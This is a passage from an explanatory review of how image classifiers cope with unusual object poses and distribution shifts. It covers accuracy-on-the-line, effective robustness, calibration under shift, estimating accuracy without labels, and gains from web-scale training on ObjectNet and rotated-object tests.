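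The researchers explain the successes by shared features. Suppose a neuron learns to detect a tail fin at many angles from the fully seen airplanes. It will then also respond to the fin of a partly seen airplane at an angle the network has never seen that airplane from. The evidence fits this explanation. In networks whose neurons responded steadily to fully seen objects, the neurons also responded more steadily to partly seen ones, and accuracy was higher. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't alter the neurons to see whether accuracy changed.

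### Common classes and rare ones

Ordinary datasets are uneven in a different way, with thousands of pictures of some classes and a handful of others. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network that learns to ignore rotation in the common classes also ignores it in the rare ones. They used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes and rotated every picture by a random angle in the image plane. They made 30 training sets, each with 4,828 pictures in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, and varied which classes were rare.

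They measured invariance by how much the network's probabilities change when a picture x becomes a rotated picture x′:

average over pictures and rotations of Σ P(y | x) · ln[P(y | x) / P(y | x′)], summing over the classes y.

The result is zero if rotation never affects the probabilities. It was low for the common classes and rose steadily as the classes got smaller. Showing the rare classes more often late in training helped, but a clear difference between common and rare classes remained, because repeating five pictures doesn't supply new rotations of them. In another test, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more rotated copies. The trend was the same, so most of it comes from the variety of rotations within a class.

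Changes in background brightness and stroke thickness gave the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues trained a second network on the whole dataset to imitate these changes, then used it to make altered copies of the training pictures. Average accuracy across classes rose from 42.2% to 50.0% for brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for thickness. The training set therefore contained useful information about these changes that the ordinary classifier had not carried over to the rare classes. The researchers didn't try this with rotation because they knew of no such network that had learned to imitate it.

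### When transfer should work in theory

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) explain mathematically why a network might not apply what it learned about rotation in one class of objects to another. They use the fact that an extremely wide network, trained in the standard way, behaves like a simpler method called kernel regression. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two pictures are. Kernel regression predicts a new picture's label by combining the training pictures' labels, with weights that depend only on these scores. The network's design fixes the scores before training starts.

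Take one picture from each of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and rotate both through N equal steps. Remove one of the 2N pictures and predict its label from the rest. Perin and Deny arrange the pictures in a circle, alternating between the classes, and assume that the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many places apart they are. A Fourier transform then splits the pattern of similarities into waves of increasing frequency, with strengths λ. The fastest wave, with strength λ_N, changes sign from each picture to the next, exactly as the labels do. The prediction error for the missing picture is

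error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all the waves).

An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and an error above 1 means that the network picks the wrong class.

In a small example with invented similarities, two digits each appear upright and upside down. Each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.2 with the same digit in the other pose, and 0.5 with either picture of the other digit. The strengths are then 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and, for the fastest wave, 0.2. The error is 5 / 1.99, or about 2.5, so the answer is wrong. If the similarity is instead 0.5 between poses of the same digit and 0.2 between different digits, the strengths are, in the same order, 1.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. The error is then about 0.67, and the answer is right.

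In both versions the network has seen the other digit in both poses, but that helps only if the missing picture looks enough like other pictures of its own class. The error is small when the classes are very dissimilar, which makes λ_N large, or when the poses are close enough that the missing one has near neighbours, which makes the average in the formula large. Real images often meet neither condition. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

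In one experiment, ordinary networks were trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees. The training data left out the upright pictures of one digit but included all eight poses of the other nine. A fully connected network, a convolutional one and a transformer all did well on new pictures in familiar poses and much worse on the missing pose. More than 1,000 passes through the training data did not help. Smaller rotation steps did help, and with enough angles the networks succeeded. The improvement was gradual, with no point at which a network seemed to have learned rotation as a general rule.

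The theory also covers convolution. If a network has global pooling and no subsampling, all shifted copies of a picture have the same similarity scores. Some of the λ values are then zero, the average in the formula becomes infinite and the error is zero, so the network handles unseen shifts perfectly. This guarantee does not extend to rotation. In practice, the pooled network's errors on rotated digits were low but not zero, which Perin and Deny explain only tentatively.

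The theory is limited because it keeps the similarity scores fixed, whereas real networks change their features during training, which Perin and Deny say might let them learn some symmetries. Their experiments also used only simple digits and two-dimensional transformations. They expect rotation in depth to be no easier, but they haven't tested it.

### Where transfer does occur

Two of these studies separate the effect of varied views from the effect of the number of pictures. Madan and colleagues kept the number of pictures constant, and Zhou and colleagues the number of original characters. In both studies, greater variety improved recognition, so another thousand upright photographs of a chair should do little to help a network recognise a chair on its side.

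The studies seem to conflict on whether views of one object help with another. In Perin and Deny's experiment, a network that had seen nine digits at every rotation still failed to recognise the tenth at unfamiliar rotations, while Cooper and colleagues found that each increase in the number of fully seen objects improved recognition of the others. The results probably differ because of how much the objects have in common. Airplanes share wings and tails, and a network that changes its features during training can learn to detect these at many angles. A 5 and an 8 share less, and the theory assumes the features are fixed. Madan and colleagues' result with increasingly distant views also suggests that resemblance to the nearest familiar picture isn't the whole explanation.

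When an object is rotated in depth, recognition depends on how much of the object the network has already seen. Transfer to new views was substantial for cars seen from several other directions within the same quarter-turn, but mostly absent for objects seen only from a narrow range of angles. A class that people nearly always photograph in the same standard pose is closer to the narrow-range case. A network trained on such photographs may recognise a bus at a moderate tilt, but it will probably recognise the underside of an overturned bus no better than if it had never seen a bus.

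## Does a good test score, or a confident answer, predict accuracy in new conditions?

For many kinds of distribution shift, a model's score on an ordinary test set closely predicts its accuracy in new conditions, provided a few other models have already been tested in those conditions. The predicted accuracy is usually well below the test score. The relation between test score and accuracy in new conditions can weaken or even reverse when models use shortcuts. A network's confidence is a poorer guide because it tends to fall less than accuracy does.

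### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers then picked out the ones that showed each class, using ImageNet's instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, ten per class.

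Accuracy on it was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, with ResNet-152 in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th on both sets. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Chance accounts for at most about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. Researchers had also spent years tuning their models on the original test pictures, but if that had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, and they lost slightly less than the old ones. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

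The researchers who built ImageNetV2 think the new pictures were a little harder. For each picture, they knew what share of the workers had picked it as an example of its class, and they matched ImageNetV2 to the original set on this measure as closely as they could. When they instead required a share of at least 70%, models lost only 3.2 points on average, and when they used the ten most-picked pictures in each class, models gained 2.1 points. The labels were correct in all three versions, so the choice of which pictures to keep changed accuracy by about 14 points.

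### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. In many cases the points fell on a line, a relationship now called "accuracy on the line".

The line is straightest after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. This turns an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. It stretches the ends of the scale, where each extra point is harder to gain. The relation is then

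Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + v,

where u and v are constants for a given pair of distributions.

Two models are enough for a rough prediction. AlexNet's accuracies on the two ImageNet test sets become 0.164 and −0.151. Those of PNASNet, the best model on the original set, are 82.9% and 72.2%, which become 0.950 and 0.589. The line through these two points has u = 0.94 and v = −0.305. ResNet-152's original score of 78.3% becomes 0.782, so the line predicts

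0.94 × 0.782 − 0.305 = 0.43,

which converts back to 66.7%. The measured accuracy was 67.0%.

R² is the share of the variation between models that a line accounts for. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. For wildlife cameras at new locations, it was 0.88 among networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.54 among networks trained from scratch. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line.

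A line also fits the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in odd positions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report an R² of 0.95 in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. An ImageNet score is therefore a good guide to which ImageNet classifiers will do best on ObjectNet, although all those from that period did badly on it.

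Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way in which such lines could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A new test set changes μ and σ but not s, so the transformed accuracies on the two sets lie on a straight line. This is meant as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that the same pictures are difficult for all models. A picture of a cow on sand doesn't fit that assumption, because it is hard for a model that uses the background and easy for one that uses shape.

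### Effective robustness

A model with a better test score will usually do better under a shift too, so higher accuracy there doesn't show that it copes with the shift unusually well. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − accuracy predicted from the in-distribution accuracy.

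For ResNet-152 in the example above, this is 67.0 − 66.7 = 0.3 points. That is less than the margin of error, so there is no sign of special robustness. (Taori and colleagues fit the line to 78 ordinary models instead of two.)

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. One of their tests counts a video frame as correct only if the model is also right on the frames around it. Networks trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels scored an average of 6.7 points above the line on this test. But that training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and the ResNet-50s among them scored 8.5 points lower on the video test than a normal ResNet-50.

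Across 204 models, only larger and more varied training data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images that models classify by whether they contain tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models that were about 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

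Their theory suggests why accuracies might not follow a line. They prove that the accuracies of linear classifiers approximately follow one when the shift moves the data in a random direction unrelated to the classifier. The relation can break down if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. Cows standing on sand have a similar effect on a classifier that relies on grass to recognize them, although nobody chose the sand for that purpose.

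In such cases, the relation can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did slightly worse at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they added a training method that pushes copies of the last layer to rely on different features. They also found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

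Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the reversal because of how they chose their models. When Teney's team kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared. Studies that keep only models with top in-distribution scores can't find it either, because they discard the models needed to see it.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one cause in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They used satellite pictures in which the region was a spurious clue to the label, and gave each picture a wrong label with probability 0.5. Among networks trained until they had memorised every label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and weakly positive with wrong labels if training stopped before the network had memorised them. In a simpler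 simulation with wrong labels, adding training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

Few real datasets have close to half their labels wrong, so the satellite result is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. In both of Sanyal and colleagues' image datasets, a spurious correlation did not reverse the relation without wrong labels. Teney and colleagues saw reversals without adding wrong labels, so memorised errors are probably not the only cause. Nobody has a good estimate of how common reversals are.

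### Whether a clean line is a good sign

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the many positive lines are not evidence that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still had a line, so they conclude that these datasets are poor tests of spurious correlation, because the misleading feature still helps in the "new" conditions.

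Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. X-rays of collapsed lungs often include a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital where most X-rays show patients already being treated. Testing it at ten such hospitals could produce a perfect line without showing that the model may fail on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

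A strong overall correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures can also hide failures within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, then searched the unfamiliar pictures for subsets on which models that were more accurate on familiar pictures did worse. For X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the pictures. For wildlife pictures from a new camera location, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total. That subset had more animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the pictures left out of it were typically like the training data, such as a bobcat in daylight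 in the middle of the frame.

A search for negative correlations could find some by luck, so the researchers used one group of models to choose the pictures and another to measure the correlation. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the pictures misclassified most often, so the chosen subsets aren't just the hard cases.

A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size in percentage points, so some of these reversals may lower accuracy only slightly. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), a news article about the work, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. That is possible, but a negative correlation only means that better models tend to do worse on those pictures, not that the best model does worst.

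### Choosing between two models

Suppose that model A scores 90% on the test set and model B scores 88%. If the linear relationship between test accuracy and field accuracy holds, A is the better choice. If a shortcut that A relies on more than B stops working in the field, B may be better. You can't tell from the test scores which case applies. Even when the linear relationship is very strong, it doesn't reliably predict which of two models with similar scores will do better. On ImageNetV2, the model that ranked first on the original test set came third, and the model that ranked fourth came first.

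Published comparisons of methods may not help much either. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that methods that do best on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They recommend using the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. Teney and colleagues advise tracking accuracy on several distributions rather than relying on one score, which also means still considering models with slightly lower test scores.

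The safest way to compare models is to test them on labelled pictures from the field. A small number can be enough if the models' accuracies differ a lot. With 100 pictures, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, so it would be easy to tell a Camelyon17 model with 95% accuracy at the new hospital from one that is guessing. Detecting a 2-point difference between models takes far more pictures.

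### Confidence under shift

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the pictures it classifies with a confidence of 0.8, it should get 80% right. Researchers usually measure this by sorting the answers into bins according to confidence and averaging the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of pictures in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

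Calibration is measured as an average over a distribution, so a classifier can be calibrated on its test set and badly miscalibrated in the field. The hypothetical classifier from earlier is right on 95% of usual poses and 30% of unusual ones. Suppose it always reports 93.7% confidence. On a test set with 2% unusual poses, it is right 93.7% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. In a field with 30% unusual poses, it is right only 75.5% of the time, so its confidence is about 18 percentage points too high.

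A classifier that gave a confidence of 0.95 for usual poses and 0.30 for unusual ones would be calibrated on both. But it would have to learn that it is less accurate on unusual poses, and the training data contain few of them. Temperature scaling, a common fix, doesn't teach the classifier this. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and developers choose the constant using held-out pictures from the same source as the training set.

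*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many ways of estimating a network's uncertainty and found that calibration generally gets worse as the data move away from the training distribution. For example, Inception-v3's confidence was slightly too low on ordinary views of Alcorn and colleagues' rendered objects, but on random poses its confidence fell much less than its accuracy did.

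Newer models make confident errors too, like the wildlife classifier that mistook hares for deer. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trained 420 models to compare calibration methods. It still treats dataset shift as a major problem and calls for closer study of how the methods behave under natural shifts. Miscalibrated confidence can still be useful, for example for choosing which pictures a person should check, as long as wrong answers usually get lower scores than right ones.

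### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled pictures from the field are often plentiful, but labels are expensive. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the classifier's confidence over the field pictures. This works if the classifier is calibrated on those pictures. For the invented classifier above, the estimate would be 93.7%, but its true accuracy is 75.5%.

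Another method uses agreement between networks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement usually does too, and for neural networks the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore estimate accuracy as follows:

1. Train several networks on the same data.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on the ordinary test set and on the unlabelled field pictures.
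3. Fit a line to these results after the probit transform.
4. Put a network's test accuracy into the equation of that line to estimate its accuracy in the field.

As an invented example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of test pictures and 80% of field pictures, and another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of −0.49. A network with a test accuracy of 85% should therefore score about 72% in the field.

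The method beat earlier ones and has a partial check. If the agreement figures don't fall on a line, the developer knows not to trust the estimate. But the study doesn't claim the pattern is universal, and networks can agree because they make the same mistake. If every network has learned that grass means cow, they will all call a camel on grass a cow. The check can also fail. If every "cat" label becomes "dog" and the pictures stay the same, agreement doesn't change but accuracy falls to zero.

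### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Two fields could supply exactly the same unlabelled pictures but have different correct labels, so that a classifier is right 90% of the time in one and 50% of the time in the other. Any method that estimates accuracy using only the pictures and the networks' answers will give the same estimate for both fields, so it must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points in at least one of them, however many unlabelled pictures it uses.

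People know from experience that a bus on its side is still a bus, but a set of upright photographs doesn't contain that information. We have to assume that the correct label stays the same in new conditions, and in some uses nobody can be sure that it does. For example, a bright patch in pictures from a new scanner could be a tumour or a flaw in the machine.

Some guarantees do exist, but they assume that the two distributions are close. Miller and colleagues cite the classical result that the difference between a model's accuracies on two distributions is no larger than a distance between them:

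|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ d(P, Q).

One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of cases. If the only change is that unusual poses go from 2% of pictures to 30%, the distance is 0.28. The classifier with 93.7% accuracy on its test set is then guaranteed at least 65.7% accuracy in the field, and its actual accuracy there is 75.5%. If the field has only poses that never occur in training, the distance is 1 and accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

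Accuracy on the line gives much more precise predictions than this because it also assumes that the new model will follow the same pattern under the shift as earlier models did. Testing the model on a random sample of labelled field pictures doesn't require that assumption. If the true accuracy is 75%, a sample of 400 will give a figure within about four percentage points of it 19 times out of 20, however different the field is from the training data. That margin holds until conditions in the field change again.

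## Have larger datasets and newer models closed the gap?

Larger and more varied training sets have closed much of the gap. On ObjectNet, accuracy has risen from 29% for a standard network in 2019 to 88% for the best model in a 2026 comparison. On rendered objects at arbitrary angles, most models tested in 2024 did much worse than people, but Google's Gemini models did about as well as people. Models are less reliable at working out which way an object is turned, and published results vary widely by model and task.

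### What large training sets had achieved by 2022

Abbas and Deny's tests with rendered objects give the clearest picture of the gap in 2022, because the 38 networks they tested had such different training sets. Rotating the objects lowered accuracy by 14.5 to 45.5 points, depending on the network. Networks trained only on the usual ImageNet classes had the lowest accuracy on the rotated objects. Those trained on the full ImageNet, with about 21,000 categories, did better, and the best had trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more. Neither the type of network nor whether it was trained with labels made much difference.

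The network with the 14.5-point drop, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had trained on 300 million pictures, but that number can't fully explain its success. A network called SWAG had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and was the most accurate of the 38 on ImageNet, but it did no better on the rotated objects. A smaller EfficientNet, trained by the same method on the same 300 million pictures as Noisy Student, was only about as good as many networks with far smaller training sets. Abbas and Deny conclude that a network has to be large enough to benefit from so much data. They also point to the training procedure, since Noisy Student was trained on artificially rotated and skewed copies of its pictures, while SWAG's pictures were only cropped and mirrored.

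Those rotated copies probably explain why the Noisy Student networks performed so well when the whole picture was rotated. The networks were less robust when the object was rotated in depth. EfficientNet-L2 recognised a forklift in every orientation, but it confused a cannon at 90 degrees with a harp or a guillotine, and a tank with a shield. When the objects were rotated around all three axes and also shrunk, its accuracy was 75%, and every other network did worse.

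The best networks also responded differently to the background. Weaker networks did better when the scenery stayed upright behind a turned object than when the whole picture turned, presumably because the upright scenery helped them. The best networks did better when the whole picture turned, and only they improved when plain grey replaced the scenery. Abbas and Deny think the mismatch between an upright scene and a tilted object lowered their accuracy. If so, large training sets had changed how the background affected the answer but had not removed its effect. Bersch and colleagues' pasting experiments in 2026 also suggest that the background still matters, since all 35 of their models, including CLIP, lost accuracy on mismatched backgrounds.

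Accuracy fell much less on real videos. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 frames from Common Objects in 3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking around ordinary objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same ten classes, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the frames as on the pictures. Walking around a chair shows its back and sides but not its underside, and the chair stays upright. So the 5.2-point drop is a better guide to ordinary changes of viewpoint, while the 14.5-to-45.5-point range is a better guide to objects that have fallen over.

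### People and networks on the same pictures

A network's errors on odd views are hard to interpret without a human score on the same pictures. Ollikka and Abbas collected human scores for this comparison. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects in 180 random rotations each, without a background, and had EfficientNet-L2 classify the pictures. For each object they kept an upright picture, a rotated one that the network classified correctly and, if there was one, a rotated one that it got wrong. This gave 147 pictures.

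The test offered two names for each picture, the right one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses, so random guessing would score 50% on average. Twenty-four people took part. In one version, the picture stayed on screen until they answered, which took two seconds on average. In the other, it appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering noise to interrupt further visual processing. Ollikka and Abbas gave the same choices to five image-only networks and seven vision-language models, all released by 2024.

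| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| SWAG, the best image-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
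| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With two options, guesses are right about half the time, so a score of 70% overstates how many pictures were recognised. If a viewer recognises a share k of the pictures and guesses the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 70.1% then corresponds to recognising about 40% of the pictures, and a score of 98.9% to about 98%. The conversion is rough because the wrong options were names that a network had rated as plausible, so a network may do worse than chance on the pictures it doesn't recognise.

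The choice of pictures also counted against the networks, since nearly half of the rotated ones were there because EfficientNet had failed on them. The five image-only networks averaged 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the rest. EfficientNet itself fails on roughly 15% of poses, going by Abbas and Deny's results. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives

0.85 × 80.0% + 0.15 × 54.2% ≈ 76%,

which is better than the reported average of 67.1% but still far below the human score. Even on the pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the best image-only network scored 82%, and people were right nearly every time.

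When people had only 40 milliseconds to look, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to about SWAG's level, but it fell much less on upright objects. Recognising a rotated object therefore seems to take extra processing in the brain, which the noise cut off. An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture, so it can't do more when an object is rotated. Ollikka and Abbas suggest that the extra processing in people may be feedback between brain areas or the gradual build-up of evidence, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

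The networks also tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and these were mostly not the ones that the hurried people got wrong. All the image-only networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognized it from its overall shape. People did badly on jellyfish, whose outline could pass for a lampshade, while the networks picked up the surface pattern.

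Gemini's result shows that by 2024 a model could match people on this test. The test can't show why Gemini did so much better than GPT-4o or Claude, because these are finished products that differ in many ways. Having the two names in the question may have helped the vision-language models revise a first guess, which image-only networks can't do, but all the chat models had that advantage. Gemini's score also excludes a few pictures on which it refused to answer.

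### ObjectNet scores since 2019

ObjectNet is the best record of progress on real photographs because researchers have reported scores on it for seven years. In 2019, ResNet-152 got 29% of the pictures right. In *MoE-ViE*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report 82.2% for EVA-18B, which has 17.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 87.0% for their own largest model, 88.0% for SigLIP 2 and 88.2% for PE-core G. PE-core G's score is the highest in their comparison, though other models may have scored higher elsewhere.

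All of these are zero-shot scores, meaning that nobody trained the model on the test's list of classes. The method comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers u, and another turns a piece of text into a list v. Training adjusts both networks so that u and v point in similar directions when the picture and caption belong together, and in different directions when they don't. This is called a contrastive loss. To classify a picture, the tester writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a chair", and picks the class c with the highest value of

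(u · v_c) / (‖u‖ ‖v_c‖).

PE-core G's accuracy on ImageNet is 85.4%, so the large gap between the two datasets has disappeared from the raw scores. The comparison isn't exact, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ObjectNet shares only 113 of them. The 59-point rise from 29% on ObjectNet may be partly due to the zero-shot method, which lets the tester supply a shorter list of names than the 1,000 classes built into a 2019 network. But a shorter list can hardly explain most of the rise, so the improvement is real and large.

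Comparing models from one family shows that the size of the model matters too:

| Model | Parameters | Picture width (pixels) | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 71.9% |
| PE-core L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| PE-core G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 88.2% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 7 points on ImageNet and by more than 16 on ObjectNet. The larger models also receive more detailed pictures, which should help with objects that take up little of the frame, so size isn't the only difference. A model small enough for a phone or a drone may not be as robust as the leading one.

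Models rank similarly on other variants of ImageNet. *IronViT* (2026) compares zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and four variants, including sets of sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that an older network had misclassified. The PE-core and SigLIP 2 models have the highest average accuracy.

An 88% average on ObjectNet doesn't show how accurate a model is on overturned objects, because the dataset varies the rotation, the room and the camera angle together, and many of its rotations are mild. The remaining 12% also includes pictures that nobody could get right, since Borji found wrong labels and objects too dark to make out. A breakdown of a current model's errors by rotation would be much more informative than a one-point gain in the average.

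### Why web data helped

CLIP was the first model to do clearly better on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so it wasn't obvious which difference caused the improvement.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, text used in training, text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts.

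Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which ruled out the number of pictures as the reason for CLIP's robustness. To test the role of text, researchers needed one set of pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original title, description and tags for 463,622 of them from the site. This text included the class name for 94% of the pictures. They then trained a CLIP model on the pictures with this text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same pictures with labels. The CLIP model followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions had not made it more robust.

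In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues tested a network with no language model, using 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, a more varied collection than ImageNet. They first trained the network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it with labels found by searching the captions for class names. It performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" attributes almost all of CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training pictures. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of web pictures that nobody has sorted into classes. In smaller experiments that held the amount of data fixed, Madan and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, likewise found that more varied views improved recognition.

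The best model in the caption experiment got only 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, and the experiment's conclusion assumes that models as accurate as the original CLIP would behave the same way. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. "Variety" is also too broad an explanation to show a developer which pictures to collect, because these experiments don't separate variety of pose from variety of background, lighting or style.

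Abbas and Deny's results seem to contradict this account, because CLIP did unusually badly on their rotated objects for a model with so much training data. They attribute this to CLIP not being fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes, some of which are narrowly defined. Ollikka and Abbas's test fits that explanation, because SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, did better than every image-only network when it had to choose between just two names. Telling CLIP in the prompt that the object might be upside down helped only slightly.

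### Whether the web already contains the test

These scores may instead be high because a training set of several hundred million web pictures includes many that look like the test pictures. The test would then no longer be out-of-distribution, and a good score on it would be weak evidence of how well a model handles conditions that the web doesn't cover.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP models do well because their training data includes pictures similar to those in the test sets. The study removed every picture from the web collection that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own training pictures do, then trained new CLIP models on the rest. Their performance didn't drop significantly, and they were still far more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

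Close copies of the test pictures are therefore not the main reason for CLIP's success. But the experiment doesn't show that the conditions themselves were new to the model. Removing the pictures most like a particular photograph of an overturned chair can leave thousands of pictures of overturned chairs in other rooms. A model trained on many of those is useful, but it isn't handling a condition missing from its training data.

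Researchers have responded by building harder tests, such as *LAION-C* (2025), which is designed to be out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data. The older ImageNet variants may no longer be out-of-distribution for these models. Outsiders can't check how much the newest encoders' training data overlaps with the test images, because some of that data is proprietary. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained on 3.5 billion captioned pictures, of which 1.5 billion are proprietary.

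Where a model's accuracy comes from matters to practical users mainly when their images are unlike those on the web. A model trained on millions of phone pictures should do well on a kitchen chair lying on its side, but these results don't show that it would do equally well with a thermal camera or unfamiliar machinery.

### Naming an object and knowing which way it is turned

A model could name objects perfectly at any angle because its features discard orientation, but then it would have no information for reporting how an object is turned. A robot that has to pick up a mug by its handle needs to recognize the mug and also determine its orientation.

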